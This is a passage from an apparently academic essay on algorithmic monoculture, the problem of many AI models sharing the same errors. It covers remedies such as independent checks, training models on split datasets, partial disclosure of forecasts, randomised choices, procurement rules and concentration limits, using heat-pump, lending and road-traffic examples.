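If every available model makes the same mistake, only a different kind of evidence can expose it. Nogueira and colleagues took their expected outputs from programs written by people, so they could detect a mistake even when all 12 models made it. A heat-pump firm could have someone read a random sample of its order records. If the base model misreads 5 percent of the records, a sample of 60 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one that it misread.

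People can make the same mistakes as the models, as the students' programs show. Knight and Leveson acknowledged that their reference program might share a fault with all the others, which their tests could not have revealed. Records of what happened, such as deliveries and payments, are a better check where they exist, although they arrive later.

### Several models from one dataset

Lenders often have to train their models on the same records. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, ask whether a single dataset can produce k accurate models that are rarely all wrong about the same applicant. Ideally, lenders would train each model on its own dataset. If each model were then wrong about an applicant with probability q, all k would be wrong with probability qᵏ.

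How much retraining on the same dataset helps depends on why the models fail. If a mistake about an applicant comes from a random choice in training, such as a network's starting weights, retraining with new choices may correct it. But if the data contain nobody like her, every new model will probably make the same mistake.

The main guarantee deals with unlucky choices. It requires a training method that would usually give the same answer about an applicant if it kept its random choices but received a different sample of records. Let s be the largest probability that the two answers differ. If q is below one half, then with probability at least 1 − √s over the draw of the data, the chance that all k models fail her is at most

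(2q + √s)ᵏ

Random choices that lead to the wrong answer on most samples each fail at least half the time, so they make up at most 2q of all choices. The √s allows for samples on which the choices don't lead to their usual answers. When q is 5 percent and s is 1 percent, the chance that all five models fail the applicant is at most 0.03 percent for at least 90 percent of datasets. A method chosen for its consistency can still produce variety because, if the sample hardly affects the answer, most of the remaining variation comes from random choices, which a developer can make afresh for each model.

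No method of this kind can supply missing information. Suppose one good applicant in 1,000 belongs to a group with an unusual work history. A dataset of 1,000 records has a 37 percent chance of containing none of these applicants, and a dataset of 5,000 has a 0.7 percent chance. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case, only more data can reduce such joint failures.

The consistent methods also need far more data than ordinary ones, by a factor that grows roughly with 1/s². Unless a lender needs that consistency for another reason, Cohen and colleagues recommend splitting the data and training each model on its own part. If a model trained on all the records has a 2 percent chance of being wrong about an applicant, and a model trained on a fifth of them has a 10 percent chance, then five models trained on separate fifths would all be wrong 0.001 percent of the time, and a majority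 of them would be wrong 0.9 percent of the time. But an applicant who approaches only one lender would face a 10 percent risk of error instead of 2 percent.

The theory covers yes-or-no decisions, and Cohen and colleagues leave for future work the case of models that share a pre-trained base. New random choices in training may do little to make the errors of such models independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), two grading models trained from one base with different random choices had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the second model to a panel was worth only 0.11 of an independent vote.

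### Reducing the weight on a shared forecast

When firms rely on a forecast because they gain by matching one another, the direct remedy is to reward only accuracy. In the heat-pump example with precise records, this reduces the forecast's weight from 1/3 to 1/9. However, the vendor has to wait for real sales figures instead of scoring assistants against one another, and loses any real benefit of agreement, such as a common standard. The change also doesn't remove inherited errors. The agents in Begin and colleagues' markets earned more when they were right, but markets of ten copies were no more accurate than a single agent.

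Firms can also protect their private information by recording their own estimates before they see the forecast. *ComplLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) goes further by training an assistant with a reward for supplying information that existing decisions lack. In controlled studies, the assistant's output improved the decisions of people and AI agents. Firms still have to pay for their own records, and a free forecast gives them a reason to stop.

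A third option is to give the forecast to only some of the firms. Cornand and Heinemann proposed this in 2008 and later revisited it for people who reason only a few steps ahead. If a fraction P of the firms receive the forecast, an informed firm knows that the others' average depends less on it. The informed firms' weight on the forecast falls to

α/(α + β(1 − rP))

so telling half the firms has the same effect on this weight as halving the coordination motive. The fraction that minimises the average individual error is (α + β)/(3rβ), or everyone if that exceeds one.

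With α at 1, β at 8 and r at 0.75, the best fraction of firms to inform is one half. The average individual error is then 0.120, compared with 0.167 if every firm has the forecast and 0.125 if none does. If the firms reason only to level 2, they overreact less, and the best fraction rises to 87 percent. Partial disclosure can help even when the forecast is only as precise as the records, provided that the firms reason fully and r is above 2/3, so it partly avoids Svensson's objection. But the uninformed firms are less accurate than the informed ones, which gives them a strong reason to get the forecast elsewhere. They can do so easily if it comes from a base model anyone can rent. Cornand and Heinemann mention that giving every firm the forecast, with a small separate error added to each copy, has the same benefit.

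### Spreading out by chance

Crowding needs a different remedy, because agents can crowd one road even when their information is correct. In the road game, Ezaki and colleagues show that the average trip takes

60 + 160 × [(m − ½)² + v]

minutes, where m is the average share of agents choosing the road that was emptier the day before, and v is how much that share varies from day to day. If each of 50 agents chooses that road with a probability of 70 percent, trips average about 67 minutes, compared with 60.8 when they toss fair coins.

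The software around the agents should make the random choice, since language models are poor at randomising. Sending different messages to different agents can also help vary their choices, but changing everyone's message at once is risky. When the researchers replaced the warning with travel times after 30 days, at least 96 percent of the agents chose the emptier road the next day and crowded it instead, though average trip times later fell from 92 minutes to between 67 and 74.

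Choosing at random does little harm when the options are equally good, as the roads are. An employer that hired at random would discard all the information in its algorithm's scores, so it should randomise only among applicants whose scores are too close to separate reliably. When all the agents need the same correct answer, a random choice only adds errors.

### Who pays for variety

A firm that gives up the best shared model becomes less accurate, while most of the benefit goes to others. Suppose ten firms use a model with an error variance of 1, and one of them switches to a weaker model with unrelated errors and a variance of 2. Its error variance doubles, while that of the ten-firm average falls from 1 to 0.83. An electricity company that plans from the average gains, but the firm has no reason to switch unless someone pays it.

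Procurement rules work best when the buyer who pays for them also benefits. A hospital group could require suppliers to name their base models, test the products together on its own cases, and pay more for a product that corrects the others' mistakes. The aircraft and railway systems are early examples of operators paying for a second program for their own safety.

Concentration limits would bind every firm, so no firm could leave the burden to its rivals. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman have proposed making it illegal for one company's algorithm to dominate a whole sector of hiring or lending, as Hedden and Raghavan note. Such a limit could increase both the average firm's error and the error of all firms' estimates averaged together. Suppose every firm uses a model with an error variance of 1, and a regulator makes them divide equally among that model and two others with error variances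 of 1.5. The average firm's error variance rises from 1 to 1.33. The error variance of the overall average, which also starts at 1, falls to 0.80 if the correlation between the models' errors is 0.4, but rises to 1.12 if the correlation is 0.77.

Monitoring doesn't change anyone's incentives, but it is cheaper than a limit and could show whether one is worthwhile. Begin and colleagues suggest that prediction markets should track the effective number of votes and consider disclosing which models traders use. Jo and colleagues write that measuring monoculture is hard "precisely when monoculture exists", so it helps that authorities can compare more systems than any one firm can.

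Monitoring is the only one of the three that financial authorities have begun to adopt, through the UK survey of firms' AI suppliers and the Bank of England's herding simulations. Creel and Hellman's ban is an academic proposal.

### Two versions of the heat-pump market

The best remedy for the heat-pump firms depends on which of their two signals is more accurate. The table covers two cases. In one, the forecast is typically off by 3,500 units and the records by 10,000. In the other, these figures are swapped. The matching reward is 0.75 in every row except the second, and the group is very large. Each cell gives the average individual error and then the group error, both measured in tens of thousands of units and then squared.

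| Remedy | Forecast much better | Forecast much worse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.118 / 0.118 | 0.167 / 0.111 |
| Reward accuracy only | 0.111 / 0.099 | 0.111 / 0.012 |
| Add a second, equally precise forecast | 0.061 / 0.061 | 0.156 / 0.125 |
| Give the forecast to half the firms | 0.556 / 0.027 | 0.120 / 0.007 |
| Withhold the forecast | 1.000 / 0 | 0.125 / 0 |

When the forecast is much better, every firm should have it, and the matching reward does little harm. A second supplier of the same quality helps most, although the table assumes that the two forecasts' errors are unrelated. If those errors have a correlation of 0.77, individual error falls only to 0.105. The firms give the forecast a weight of 0.97, so a corrupted file that adds 30,000 units would move their average by about 29,000. The firms should also pay for a check that doesn't use a language model, and keep their own records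 in case the forecast fails.

When the forecast is much worse, changing the reward is the best remedy for the firms. Adding a second supplier is a poor choice because the firms rely more on the better forecast. Individual error stays higher than it would be with no forecast, and group error rises. If nobody can change the reward, giving the forecast to half the firms is slightly better for them than withholding it.

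In both cases, an electricity company that needs only the average can more simply ask each firm for the estimate from its own records and let the firm use the forecast for its own decisions. This works only if the records' errors are unrelated, so the company should first find out whether the firms all used the same base model to read them.
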